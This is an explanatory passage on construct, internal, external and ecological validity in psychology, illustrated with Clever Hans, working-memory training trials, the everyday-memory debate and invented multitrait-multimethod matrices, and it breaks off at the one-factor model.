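Construct validity is broader here than it was for Cronbach and Meehl, who were writing about tests. In 1979 it mainly covered the names researchers give to causes and effects, and the 2002 version extends it to people and settings. Many studies found that jail did no more than milder penalties, such as fines, to stop drunk drivers from reoffending. Researchers then asked whether drivers actually experience jail as the more severe punishment. They were questioning whether the studies had really compared severe penalties with mild ones, not whether the results were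 correct.

Shadish and colleagues also describe a study of "disadvantaged" workers that admitted people with low incomes or on welfare, including highly skilled people who had just lost their jobs. Settings can be mislabelled too, since "psychology clinic" could mean a few graduate students treating undergraduates or a large centre with full-time professionals. A memory test is normally the outcome measure in an experiment, so the older question of whether a test measures what it claims to measure is one part of the broader question of whether a study's labels are accurate.

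Many researchers have gone back to Campbell's original pair, internal and external validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021), in *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, complain that scientists and philosophers now often speak as if these two covered everything an experiment could show. Questions about constructs are then treated as questions about one or the other. They think this encourages the assumption that each experiment supports exactly one conclusion, when people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results.

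### A night without sleep

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher randomly assigns 100 people to sleep normally and another 100 to stay awake all night in the laboratory. In the morning everyone hears a list of 30 words, and twenty minutes later they write down as many as they can remember. The people who slept recall an average of 18 words and those who stayed awake recall 14, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group.

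The standard error of the difference is √(25/100 + 25/100), or about 0.7 words, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2.6 to 5.4 words. Because people were assigned to the two groups by lot, any difference between the groups before the experiment, in age, intelligence or something nobody thought to measure, is due to chance, which the confidence interval allows for. If everybody finished the study and took the test under the same conditions, the researcher can safely conclude that the night awake lowered the scores.

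But she cannot yet say that it impaired memory. To write down a word, a person has to take it in, retain it for twenty minutes and make the effort to report it. Suppose the sleepers take in 24 of the 30 words, retain three quarters of those and report everything they retain, which gives 18. A fall at any one of these stages could produce the other group's average of 14.

| What the night awake reduced | Words taken in | Share of those retained | Share of retained words reported | Words recalled |
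|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the sleepers) | 24 | 75% | 100% | 18 |
| Memory | 24 | 58% | 100% | 14 |
| Attention | 18.7 | 75% | 100% | 14 |
| Motivation | 24 | 75% | 78% | 14 |

Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval but would not help the researcher choose among the explanations in the last three rows, since they all predict the same score. She could instead ask people to repeat each word aloud as they hear it, which would show how many they had taken in. She could also pay a random half of each group for every word recalled. If the paid sleepers still averaged 18 while the paid people in the other group rose from 14 to 17, low motivation would be the likely reason for three of the four missing words, unless money also made people listen more carefully.

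These additions may weaken the causal conclusion. Shadish and colleagues warn that measuring an outcome in several ways makes a study more burdensome, so more participants drop out. Suppose 20 exhausted people, who would have averaged 9 words, go home before the recall test. The other 80 in their group would average 15.25, and the gap between the two groups would shrink from 4 words to 2.75. The groups that took the test would no longer be comparable, even though the lots were drawn fairly.

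A researcher also has to label the cause. People who lose sleep during a night in a laboratory may also be bored, hungry or annoyed with the researcher. To attribute an effect to the lost sleep, she has to assume that these other conditions did not matter, or test them separately. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that the recent enthusiasm for internally valid research designs has led researchers to neglect such assumptions, even though understanding causes depends on them.

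### A sound test and the wrong groups

Now suppose that the recall test is an excellent measure of memory, and the researcher gives it to people who already sleep a lot or a little. Long sleepers average 18 words and short sleepers 14. The gap is the same as before, and this time she can conclude that the short sleepers have worse memories. But she can't conclude that their sleep is the cause, because she didn't assign how much each person slept.

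In this second invented study, 90 per cent of the long sleepers are under 40 and the rest are over 70, while the proportions are reversed among the short sleepers. The younger people average 18.5 words and the older people 13.5, however long they sleep. The long sleepers average 0.9 × 18.5 + 0.1 × 13.5 = 18 words, and the short sleepers average 0.1 × 18.5 + 0.9 × 13.5 = 14, so age accounts for the whole gap. Shadish and colleagues call this threat to internal validity "selection", and a better memory test would not remove it.

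The researcher could compare people of the same age, but short sleepers may also be more anxious, work more nights or be in worse health. She can adjust only for differences she has thought of and measured, whereas random assignment also balances the others, on average.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, thought the taps showed that the horse could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and published the results in English as *Clever Hans* in 1911.

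In one set of trials, Hans had to tap out a number written on a card. He was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent when the questioner did not. In another set, Hans wore large blinders. He was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to movements his questioners did not know they were making. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Pfungst found that he could start and stop the tapping by making the same movements on purpose.

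Hans's scores were reliable and, under ordinary conditions, nearly perfect. They were a poor measure of arithmetic because they depended on his skill at reading people. Pfungst discovered this with experiments that had good internal validity. He changed one thing at a time and showed that the questioner's knowledge and visibility caused the right answers. A well-controlled experiment can therefore be evidence about construct validity if it varies something that should affect the scores under one interpretation but not the other. If Hans had been calculating, the questioner's knowledge of the answer should not have affected his scores.

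### Training working memory

Researchers had to deal with both kinds of validity when they asked whether people can raise their intelligence by practising a memory task. In the n-back task, a person follows a series of items and responds whenever the current one matches the item *n* steps earlier. In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*, Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) used a double version, with squares that appeared in different places on a screen and letters played through headphones. The value of *n* rose or fell with the person's performance. Young adults trained for 8 to 19 days, and a control group took only the tests before and after the training period.

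The tests asked people to complete patterns as a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. The trained group improved by 0.65 standard deviations and the control group by 0.25. People who trained longer gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that the training had raised fluid intelligence.

The control group's improvement suggests that taking such a test once makes the next one easier, and comparing the groups accounts for this. But the trained group also had regular contact with the researchers, put in weeks of effort and had reason to expect an improvement. Any of these could have raised their scores without a change in working memory. Each person also took only one kind of pattern test, and someone who gets better at pattern puzzles has not necessarily become better at solving unfamiliar problems in general.

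Redick and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training*, designed a trial to meet both objections. They randomly assigned young adults to 20 sessions of double n-back training, 20 sessions of a visual search task that also became harder as people improved, or no training. Before, during and after training, everyone took several tests of fluid intelligence and tests of working memory, multitasking, knowledge and speed. Both trained groups got much better at the task they practised, but the n-back group did not gain more than the other groups on any ability test.

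The trial is strong evidence against a large benefit but is less informative about a small one, since only 24 people completed the n-back training and 29 completed the visual search. With groups of that size, the trial could easily miss a true gain of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are better suited than single studies to finding small effects. *Working Memory Training Revisited* (Soveri and colleagues, 2017) combined 203 results from 33 randomized trials of n-back training in healthy adults. People improved by about 0.6 standard deviations on n-back tasks they had not practised, but only about 0.2 on tests of fluid intelligence. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including working memory training. The average benefit for abilities unlike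 the trained task was about zero after adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

N-back training clearly makes people better at n-back tasks. Whether this improvement reflects better working memory depends partly on whether the n-back task measures working memory, which psychologists dispute. The case that the training raises intelligence is now weak.

### Where does a placebo effect belong?

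The people kept awake in the sleep experiment know they have missed a night's sleep, and may do badly because they expect to. It is hard to say whether this would be a failure of internal validity, because something other than sleep loss lowered the scores, or of construct validity, because "sleep loss" does not fully describe what the researcher did to them.

Sources differ on which type of validity is threatened when participants react to the study itself. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* puts participants' guesses about the purpose of a study under construct validity. The textbook chapter *Persistent Validity Problems* treats "social interaction threats", which arise when the groups in an experiment affect each other, as threats to internal validity. Economists have also linked participants' attempts to meet an experimenter's expectations to external validity. In *Artificiality,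 Reactivity, and Demand Effects in Experimental Economics*, Jimenez-Buedo and Guala consider that link potentially misleading.

The inventors of the typology changed their minds about where some threats to validity belong. One of these is compensatory rivalry, in which a control group tries harder to show that it can match the treated group. In one education experiment, commercial contractors earned more if their pupils learned more, and ordinary teachers, who might lose their jobs if the contractors succeeded, may have worked unusually hard. Shadish and colleagues report that Cook and Campbell's 1979 book listed rivalry under internal validity, and they reclassify it under construct validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo say that it was first listed under external validity, but Shadish's colleagues were Cook and Campbell themselves, so their account of the earlier list is more reliable.

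Shadish and colleagues justify the move by defining a threat to internal validity as something that could have happened without the treatment and could have produced the same result. Noisy building work outside the sleepless group's test room would qualify, but the teachers' rivalry would not, because it arose only when the experiment brought in the contractors. The rivalry was part of the contrast between the two groups, and leaving it out of the description of that contrast would be a mistake.

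By this rule, placebo effects fall under construct validity. If patients improve because a doctor gave them a pill, then giving the pill did cause the improvement, and the error is to credit the drug inside it.

However, the rule leads to a different result if the researcher describes the treatment more narrowly, even though the patients and the pill are the same. Suppose she says from the start that the treatment is the chemical in the pill. A sugar pill would also raise the patients' hopes, so those hopes could arise without the treatment, and under the rule they are a threat to internal validity.

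The best answer to this objection is to specify what internal validity refers to. In 1986 Campbell proposed renaming it "local molar causal validity". "Local" limits the conclusion to the people, place and time of the study, and "molar" means the cause is the whole package people received. Shadish and colleagues give the example of psychotherapy, where the package includes the conversation, the therapist's framed degrees and the payment arrangements. If internal validity always concerns the whole package, expectations produced by the treatment always belong under construct validity.

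This makes the border clear, but a doctor wants to know whether the drug works, and learning that "the whole package" works may not help her much. Internal validity in this sense still matters because the two kinds of problem need different remedies, though the psychometrician Lee Cronbach dismissed it as "trivial, past-tense, and local". Random assignment takes care of differences in age or health that existed before the study, but it cannot remove an expectation that the treatment itself creates, however many people take part. For that, the researcher needs a comparison group with the same expectation, such as patients who take a sugar pill. Redick and colleagues' visual search group had a similar purpose, but it would serve it fully only if people expected as much from visual search as from memory training.

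Researchers also need to separate different kinds of expectation. *Reactivity in social scientific experiments* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2021) distinguishes placebo effects from reactivity, people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone is studying them. Patients may hope for a cure whenever they see a doctor, so hope may be a real part of what the treatment does for them in everyday life. But they can try to please an experimenter only in an experiment, so a result produced by that wish may disappear when the study ends.

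### Reichardt's objection to the typology

In a 2008 conference paper that *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) quotes at length, the methodologist Charles Reichardt argued that construct validity, as Shadish and colleagues define it, is the same thing as external validity. He starts from their remark that the right construct depends on the context. In an experiment the context is a causal claim, so a label fits the participants only if the claim remains true of everyone the label covers. For example, a sample of second-year students represents "young adults" if the treatment affects young adults in the same way, and "humans" if it affects all humans in that way. Whether an effect holds for people outside the sample is a question of external validity.

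Reichardt's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to outcomes. "Sleep loss impairs memory" sounds like a claim about memory in general. If a night without sleep lowered recall of word lists but didn't affect scores on any other memory test, most psychologists would want a narrower label.

*The Campbellian construct validity* replies that two kinds of validity are equivalent only if each guarantees the other, and that neither does. A sample may represent second-year students perfectly even though the effect does not extend to pensioners. An effect may also be the same in two very different groups, whether or not the researcher has described either group correctly. The same holds for measures. A night awake might impair word recall and reaction speed to the same degree, but that would not make the recall test a measure of reaction speed.

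The paper also points out that Reichardt's criterion would make labels change with the results. The same students would represent "humans" if a treatment affected everyone alike, but only "young adults" if it did not. This is the stronger reply, because it doesn't depend on how strictly one takes the word "equivalent". What a sample represents should depend on who is in it, and what a test represents should depend on what it measures. An experimenter needs some idea of both before she can say what her treatment has affected. Reichardt's later textbook on quasi-experiments still has separate sections on construct, internal, statistical conclusion and external validity.

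## How construct validity differs from external and ecological validity

Construct validity and external validity both concern how far an experimenter can generalize from a particular study. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* treats construct validity as a matter of representation, or whether the researcher's general terms fit what she studied, and external validity as a matter of extrapolation, or whether the effect holds in other cases.

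In 1976 Fortin and Kirouac published a study of patients at a Montreal hospital who were waiting for abdominal or chest surgery. Between 15 and 20 days before the operation, nurses showed the patients round the hospital and taught them basic facts about surgery. The researchers later took ten measures of recovery, including how many painkillers each patient needed. A critic could question the study's construct validity in two ways. Stoical patients may ask for fewer painkillers however they feel, so a low count may not mean a good recovery. Perhaps only the facts helped and not the tour, in which case "patient education" is too broad a name for the cause. External validity concerns whether the course would also help other patients, such as heart patients in Toronto.

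Construct questions can arise without any causal claim, as when someone points out that the "private hospitals" in a study were all non-profit. External validity always concerns a causal relationship, so researchers investigate it by repeating the comparison under different conditions. For example, one programme for drug users worked in rural areas but not in cities, perhaps because drugs are easier to get in a city. External validity also covers extrapolation from a group to one person. A woman with advanced breast cancer may ask whether a drug that improves average survival would improve hers. Shadish and colleagues usually ask only whether an effect keeps the same direction, because few effects in social life are the same size everywhere.

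Suppose a pill raises digit span by one digit in both students and pensioners, in every country where researchers test it. The finding has high external validity, but the pill may improve concentration without improving memory. Repeating the trial in more countries would not show whether memory improved.

### Brunswik's cues

Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean something close to external validity, but Egon Brunswik introduced the term in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue available to the senses and the distant property it signals. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, apply his ideas to a judge deciding whether to grant bail. The judge cannot observe whether a defendant will abscond, but can find out whether the defendant has a permanent address. The ecological validity of the address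 is its correlation with absconding across the cases that come before the court.

Vision poses the same problem. The size of an object's image on the retina is roughly proportional to the object's size divided by its distance, so the image alone is an uncertain guide to the object's size. The table shows an invented environment of four objects.

| Object | Size | Everyday distance | Image (size ÷ distance) | Image if every object is 10 m away |
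|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Chair | 1 m | 2 m | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Car | 4 m | 20 m | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| House | 10 m | 25 m | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At everyday distances, an object's size correlates at only about .20 with the size of its image on the retina. If every object is 10 metres away, the correlation is perfect. Brunswik complained that some experiments on size perception kept the distance constant in this way. These experiments can't show whether people are judging the size of the object or of its image, because the two sizes always vary together.

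Brunswik's remedy was **representative design**, which requires researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design* that results generalize only to the circumstances or objects the researcher has sampled. In a study Brunswik published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student at intervals over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object. After 180 of these situations, Brunswik could generalize to the things this student normally saw. But he had sampled only one person, so he could not generalize to other people.

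Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense is the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, such as an image and a chair, both of which a researcher can measure. A test score is also a cue, but it indicates a hidden capacity such as memory, which nobody can measure directly, so a researcher can't establish construct validity by calculating the same kind of correlation.

### From cues to everyday life

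*Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research* (Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues, 2024) traces how the term's meaning changed. In the 1960s and 1970s, experimental psychologists began using it for how closely an experiment paralleled cause and effect in ordinary life. By the 1980s, psychologists were using it to ask whether IQ scores alone could explain how people managed outside the testing room. A 1996 textbook for neuropsychologists, who assess the effects of brain injury and disease, defined it as covering both a test's resemblance to everyday tasks and its ability to predict everyday behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still combines the two ideas, defining ecological validity as how far a research context is indicative of real-world environments or can be generalized to them.

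*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes another definition of ecological validity, from the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner. He called a study ecologically valid if the participants' surroundings had the properties the researcher thought they had, so his definition requires neither resemblance nor prediction. By this definition, an unfamiliar laboratory is a good place to study how children react to unfamiliar places, but not how they behave at home. This is closer to construct validity than to external validity, because it concerns whether the researcher has described the setting correctly.

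### The dispute over everyday memory

Psychologists' arguments over whether research should resemble everyday life were fiercest in the study of memory. In 1978 the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser opened the first conference on practical aspects of memory by attacking a century of laboratory work. In his most famous line, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, he said that psychologists had hardly ever studied any interesting or socially important aspect of memory. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Neisser also thought that the best-established laws of memory were obvious even to kindergarten children. He doubted that experiments using materials such as lists of unrelated words would generalize to ordinary life.

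In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) replied to Neisser with a parable about chemists who want to abandon their test tubes and study rising dough and rusting armour instead. Banaji and Crowder accused him of confusing a study's resemblance to ordinary life with the generality of its results. If they had to choose, they would accept artificial methods to get general results.

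Some of the studies they criticized were easy to fault. In one, a psychologist kept records of a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia with his wife. About three months later, she estimated how often each of 27 events, such as posting a card, had occurred, and she did better than people who had not been on the trip. Another study asked drivers and witnesses about real traffic accidents and related their memories to their stereotypes of bad drivers. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable, and the researcher measured the stereotypes after the accidents, so the accidents might have caused the stereotypes.

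Banaji and Crowder's best example in favour of the laboratory involves digit span. In 1975 Baddeley and colleagues found that people can repeat fewer words if the words take longer to say. Ellis and Hennelly noticed that digits have longer names in Welsh than in English. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse than English ones on digit span but not on other parts of an IQ test, and reported this result in 1980. The word-length effect therefore had external validity, since it held in schools as well as in the laboratory. The result also added to the evidence from Mandarin speakers that digit span depends partly on language, which is a problem for the test's construct validity.

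*American Psychologist* soon printed a set of replies. One of them, *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), objected that people, unlike chemicals, adapt to their surroundings and also choose and change them. This is a good reason to study people in more than one setting, though it doesn't show that any particular laboratory result is wrong. The memory researcher Endel Tulving thought the whole debate made too much of a minor issue.

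Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that Banaji and Crowder were attacking a position that nobody held by the end of the 1980s. Neisser had written in 1976 that he did not want to end laboratory experiments, and by 1988 he was praising recent ones. Kvavilashvili and Ellis agree that artificial experiments can produce general results. In 1897 Adolf Jost reported that people recalled three times as many nonsense syllables when they spread 24 repetitions over twelve days instead of three. Later researchers found that spacing also helped pupils learn spellings and postal workers learn to type postcodes. Jost's experiment alone could not have shown this, and Kvavilashvili and Ellis say that memory researchers have too seldom checked whether their laboratory findings hold for practical tasks like these.

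In *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (1996), Koriat and Goldsmith found that laboratory and everyday-memory researchers were arguing about what to study, how to study it and where, often all at once. The two groups also differed about what memory is. Laboratory researchers tended to treat it as a storehouse and count how much people retrieved from it. Everyday-memory researchers cared more about whether a person's account matched what had happened.

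Suppose two people witness a robbery with 20 details worth remembering. Anna reports 10 details, all correct. Ben reports 16, of which 12 are correct. Ben has recalled more of the robbery (60 per cent against 50), but Anna is more accurate (100 per cent against 75). Moving the test from a laboratory to a street would not show who has the better memory. The researcher first has to decide what she means by a good memory, so this part of the dispute is about construct validity.

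### The trouble with "the real world"

Holleman and colleagues argue that people who call for ecological validity don't help researchers unless they specify which part of the real world an experiment should imitate. They compare the current debate to one between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills at the end of the nineteenth century. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

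Calling laboratory tasks too simple raises the same difficulty. Vision researchers often use Gabor patches, blurred striped discs that are simple in the sense that a short formula can describe them. A participant may still find them stranger than a photograph of zebras. Whether a task is simple or natural therefore depends on whose point of view matters and for what purpose.

Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to name the situation they care about. In one experiment, researchers recorded how often people looked at each other while baking a cake together, and compared the results with other "real-world" interactions. Holleman and colleagues would rather speak of "cake-baking attention" and find out separately what happens when people share a meal or sit in a waiting room. This is sound advice, provided that researchers then look for what the situations have in common, because a separate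 theory of attention for every activity would be of little use.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects less to the change in meaning, since scientific terms often evolve. But it too criticizes researchers for using ecological validity as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's.

### Tests that look like cooking and shopping

Clinicians who use a test to judge whether a patient can live alone need to know what "ecologically valid" means. Suchy and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of lifelike tests of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, organize and carry out goal-directed actions. The tests included cooking, shopping and running errands. Only 28 of the studies defined ecological validity. Fourteen definitions required a test both to resemble everyday life and to predict how people function in it, ten required only prediction,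 and four required only resemblance.

Some of the other studies treated a correlation with other executive function tests as evidence of ecological validity, and some counted a test's ability to tell patients from healthy people. Another 26 called a test ecologically valid without defining the term or tying it to their results. In 12 of these, the reviewers could not work out what the authors meant. The review covered only lifelike tests, and only studies with some form of the word "ecological" in the title, abstract or keywords, so the figures do not describe psychology as a whole.

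Researchers can mistake a test's resemblance to everyday activities for proof of its ecological validity. In 1998 Burgess and colleagues wrote that tests based on real-world activities were "inherently ecologically valid", which would make it unnecessary to check whether they predict anything. In 2009 Chevignard and colleagues checked this for a children's cooking test, using a definition of ecological validity that included prediction of everyday functioning. They found no association between the test and two measures of daily functioning, but still called it ecologically valid. The study had only ten patients with brain injuries, and in a group of ten even a correlation of .60 could easily be due to chance. The result therefore doesn't support the test's ecological validity, though it is only weak evidence against it.

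Suchy and colleagues ask authors to define ecological validity or replace it with a more concrete term, such as criterion validity. Replacing it seems better for most clinical tests, because a doctor who reads that a score correlates with patients' ability to manage their own medicines knows what the researchers found and won't mistake it for a claim that the test looks realistic.

### A supermarket and a word list

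Suppose a clinic sends patients round a supermarket to collect twenty items from memory, and counts how many they find in fifteen minutes. To do well, a patient has to remember the items, plan a route and walk fast enough. In a second test, patients recall a list of unrelated words in a quiet room.

To compare the tests, assume that memory, planning and mobility are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The supermarket score is the sum of all three. Everyday shopping depends on the same sum plus luck, which also has a variance of 1. The word-list score is memory plus random error with a variance of 0.25. These assumptions give the following correlations.

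| Correlation with | Supermarket test | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | .58 | .89 |
| Everyday shopping, if people rely on memory | .87 | .45 |
| Everyday shopping, if people take a written list | .67 | 0 |

The supermarket test shows how well patients shop better than the word list does, but it is a worse measure of memory. A man with an excellent memory and a bad hip would get a low score. If the clinic claims to test memory, his hip is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. If it claims to test his ability to shop alone, walking is part of the construct, and the word list is the less valid measure because it leaves out both walking and planning.

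In the last row, people start writing down what they need. Memory no longer affects their shopping, so the word list no longer predicts their shopping, but the word list still measures memory as well as it did before.

### When a failed prediction counts

A test's failure to predict everyday behaviour counts against its construct validity only if the theory of the construct implies that the test should predict that behaviour. Banaji and Crowder cite a similar point that the psychologist Douglas Mook made about Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys. Harlow offered the monkeys artificial mothers made of wire or terry cloth. He wanted to test the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger, not to predict what monkeys would do in a jungle. The theory also had implications for behaviour in the laboratory, so the monkeys' preference for cloth counted against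 it even though the setting was unnatural.

Some constructs have few consequences for everyday behaviour. One example is iconic memory, the very brief persistence of visual information after a flash. A theory of iconic memory might predict how many letters people can report from a display that lasts a fraction of a second, but not how well they remember what to buy at the shop. If scores on an iconic memory test did not correlate with this kind of everyday memory, that would be no reason to doubt that the test measured iconic memory.

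Executive functions are different because, according to Suchy and colleagues, they are critical for many daily activities. If a large study found that an executive function test predicted none of those activities, psychologists would have to doubt the test, the theory or the study's measures of daily life. Those measures are often questionnaires that patients or their relatives fill in, and a patient with poor insight may report no difficulties.

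How strongly memory scores should correlate with everyday behaviour depends on how people live. A psychologist who thinks that a poor memory makes people miss appointments should expect word-list scores to correlate with missed appointments. If she also thinks that diaries make up for a poor memory, she should expect a weaker correlation among people who keep a diary. A correlation near zero among diary-keepers would then fit her theory, but the same result among people without diaries would count against either the theory or the word list as a test of memory. She needs to make these predictions before collecting the data, because otherwise she could blame diaries for any correlation that turned out too low.

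## How evidence for construct validity is gathered

After stating what a theory predicts, a psychologist needs data that could prove the theory wrong. Comparing groups is often the easiest way to start. For example, Cronbach and Meehl cite Thurstone and Chave, who checked a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by showing that churchgoers and other people scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, few psychologists would have trusted the questionnaire. But a near-perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people attend church reluctantly and others approve of it without attending. For the same reason, Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren.

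A difference between groups usually has many possible explanations, so psychologists also look at how several measures correlate with one another.

### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that researchers should measure at least two traits by at least two methods, because a score always depends partly on the trait and partly on how it is measured. Variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring is called **method variance**. For example, quick fingers help a child on any timed computer task, and a teacher who likes a child may rate her highly on everything, a bias called the halo effect. Edward Thorndike inferred a halo effect in 1920 from ratings of teachers, in which intelligence and quality of voice correlated at .63.

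In the invented study below, 200 children take a timed memory task and a timed attention task on a computer, and their teachers rate each child's memory and attention. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Memory, computer | Attention, computer | Memory, teacher | Attention, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, computer | (.80) | | | |
| Attention, computer | .35 | (.80) | | |
| Memory, teacher | .50 | .20 | (.85) | |
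| Attention, teacher | .20 | .50 | .40 | (.85) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, by four criteria.

1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero. Both correlations here are .50.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, which are .20.
3. Preferably, they should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are .35 for the computer tasks and .40 for the ratings.
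4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method the researcher uses. Testing this takes at least three traits. If memory correlates more with attention than with reading speed on the computer, it should do so in the teachers' ratings too.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of **convergent validity**, which means that measures of the same construct agree. The other three criteria concern **discriminant validity**, which means that measures of different constructs agree less closely.

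The invented figures are based on the assumptions that memory and attention correlate at .40 and that the intended trait accounts for half the variance in every measure. Different traits measured by different methods therefore correlate at .50 × .40 = .20. The shared method adds .15 to the correlation between the computer tasks and .20 to the correlation between the ratings.

The intended trait might instead account for only 15 per cent of the variance, and the method for 45 per cent on the computer and 65 per cent in the ratings. Memory and attention would still correlate at .40 because the children are the same.

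| | Memory, computer | Attention, computer | Memory, teacher | Attention, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, computer | (.80) | | | |
| Attention, computer | .51 | (.80) | | |
| Memory, teacher | .15 | .06 | (.85) | |
| Attention, teacher | .06 | .15 | .71 | (.85) |

The two measures of memory now correlate at .15, barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200. That is higher than .06 but far lower than the .51 and .71 between different traits measured the same way. The reliabilities have not changed, so a researcher who checked only those would notice nothing wrong. A researcher who used only the computer tasks might report that good memory depends heavily on attention, when much of the correlation comes from finger speed.

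Campbell and Fiske warn that method variance can make a false theory look true. A theory might predict that trait A correlates with trait B but not with trait C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour, the prediction may hold only because A and B share a method.

When two measures of one trait disagree, one or both may not work, or the trait may not be a single thing. For example, a teacher's rating might reflect how well a child remembers instructions over a school day, while a computer task tests memory for pictures over ten seconds. If the two barely correlate, "memory" may be too broad a name for what either one measures.

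### What real matrices looked like

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were closer to the second table. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, but the rating and the test of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. A 1937 study of rats had the same problem. Hunger and thirst measured on an activity wheel correlated at .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. But hunger on the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger measured in a box where the rats had to cross an obstruction.

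The best results came from ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits by staff, teammates and the trainees themselves. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at .71, and teammates' ratings correlated with self-ratings at .46. Even here, trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness.

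Campbell and Fiske did not search the literature systematically, so their collection cannot show how common such failures were. It does show that a respectable-looking correlation can mean little until it is compared with the others in the matrix. Evidence of discriminant validity is also never complete, because a researcher who shows that a memory test differs from the attention and reading tests she included has not ruled out overlap with traits she did not measure.

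What counts as method depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with every statement is a nuisance to a psychologist using a questionnaire to measure anxiety, but another psychologist may want to study it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore treat the traits and the methods in the matrix as equally worth studying. They apply the criteria to data from 18,047 students, using school subjects such as physics and biology in place of methods, because a student's interest in physics is more than a distorted measure of general interest.

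Marsh and colleagues also object that Campbell and Fiske's original criteria use raw correlations, which random error weakens, and come with no significance tests. One alternative, a statistical model with a latent variable for every trait and every method, often fails to produce usable estimates, even from simulated data built to fit it. Marsh and colleagues instead estimate error-free correlations from several indicators of each trait and then apply the criteria to those.

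### Correcting for unreliable scores

There is a simpler way to allow for random error. If the errors in two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they leave the covariance between the tests alone but increase each test's variance, which lowers the correlation. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities undoes this:

r_true = r_observed / √(rel_x · rel_y).

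For example, if a memory test and an attention test correlate at .30 and have reliabilities of .60 and .50, the corrected correlation is .30 / √(.60 × .50), or about .55. This estimates how error-free scores on the two tests would correlate. A school that wants to predict one score from the other has only the actual scores, so .30 is the relevant figure.

The correction gives the wrong result when the two tests' errors are correlated. A child who slept badly may do worse on both tests, and Campbell and Fiske note that errors within one method tend to be correlated. If these shared errors contribute .10 of the observed correlation of .30, only .20 comes from the true scores, and the corrected correlation should be .20 / √.30, or about .37. The result is also too high if the researcher underestimates the reliabilities, which can happen if she retests the children a year later, when some have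 improved more than others. If she estimates the reliabilities at .30 and .25, the formula gives an impossible correlation of 1.10.

Even with correct reliabilities, the formula removes only random error. In the second invented table, it raises the correlation between memory and attention on the computer from .51 to .51 / .80 = .64, further from the true correlation of .40 between the two traits. Correcting the correlation across methods gives only .06 / √(.80 × .85), or about .07.

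Agreement between methods is a better standard than reliability for judging discriminant validity. In that table, measures of the same trait by different methods correlate at only .15, so a correlation of .06 between different traits is relatively large. Dividing .06 by .15 recovers the .40, because the two invented methods have nothing in common. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues generally that researchers should judge discriminant validity against convergent correlations, not against 1 or the tests' reliabilities.

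### The one-factor model

Suppose that several tests correlate because they all depend on one latent variable. The **one-factor model** expresses this as

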